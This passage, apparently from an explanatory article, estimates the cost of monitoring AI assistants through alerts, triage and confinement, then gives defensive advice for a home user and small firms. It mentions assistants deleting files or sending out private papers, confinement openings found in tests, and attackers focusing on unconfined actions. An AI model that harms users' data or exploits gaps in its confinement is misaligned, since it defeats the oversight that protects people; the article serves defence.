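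| Illustrative case | Alerts a day | Hours to read them | Analysts for that work | Harmful actions missed a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,010 | 168 | 37 | 0.7 |
| False-alarm rate ten times lower | 110 | 18 | 4 | 0.7 |
| AI triage with 5% of real alerts lost | 109 | 18 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Confinement of 80% of actions | 202 | 34 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
| Confinement and the lower false-alarm rate | 22 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

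Confinement saves less work than a tenfold cut in false alarms, but it is the only change here that also makes successful attacks rarer. Both changes together leave less than one person's work. The company would still need 5.25 analysts to keep somebody awake at all hours, so it makes more sense to hire a provider for the nights.

The result depends on the confinement working, and the containers in IBM's tests had openings that their developers had missed. Attackers would also concentrate on the remaining 20%, where assistants send mail and use passwords. Even so, CISA and the FBI both recommend tight permissions, and the FBI also recommends that companies replace permanent credentials for programs with short-lived ones. These measures annoy employees whose assistants can then do less, which may be why companies often find it easier to buy another monitoring product.

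### Who does this at home

Nobody watches Anna's own laptop at night. Antivirus software blocks known malware without her help. Her bank and mail provider may notice a strange payment or login, but they see only their own services. If an assistant deletes her photographs or sends out her tax papers, she has to discover it herself.

EDR software wouldn't help her much. At the rates assumed for her employer, one laptop with 500 actions a day would produce a false alarm every two days and a real alert about every 200 days. She would have to dismiss about a hundred false alarms, most of them about programs she has never heard of, for each real alert, and she would probably turn the warnings off before the first real one arrived.

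Anna's best defence is to confine the assistant, so that less needs watching, and to keep backups it can't reach. Skinner repeats ordinary advice from Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to install updates, use a different password for every account and turn on two-factor authentication. This protects against someone who steals a password, but not against an assistant that is already logged in.

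A small firm's security team is often one person who also handles general IT support, or an outside IT company that answers the phone until six. The FBI suggests starting with one service that customers depend on, such as a payment page, and testing two protections the firm already has, such as ending a user's session. The firm should also ask its IT company what changes it can make after hours. If it can't make any, the firm can pay for night cover, use a few reliable rules to isolate laptops automatically, or forbid assistants to run when nobody is at work. The last option is free and would hardly inconvenience most small firms.
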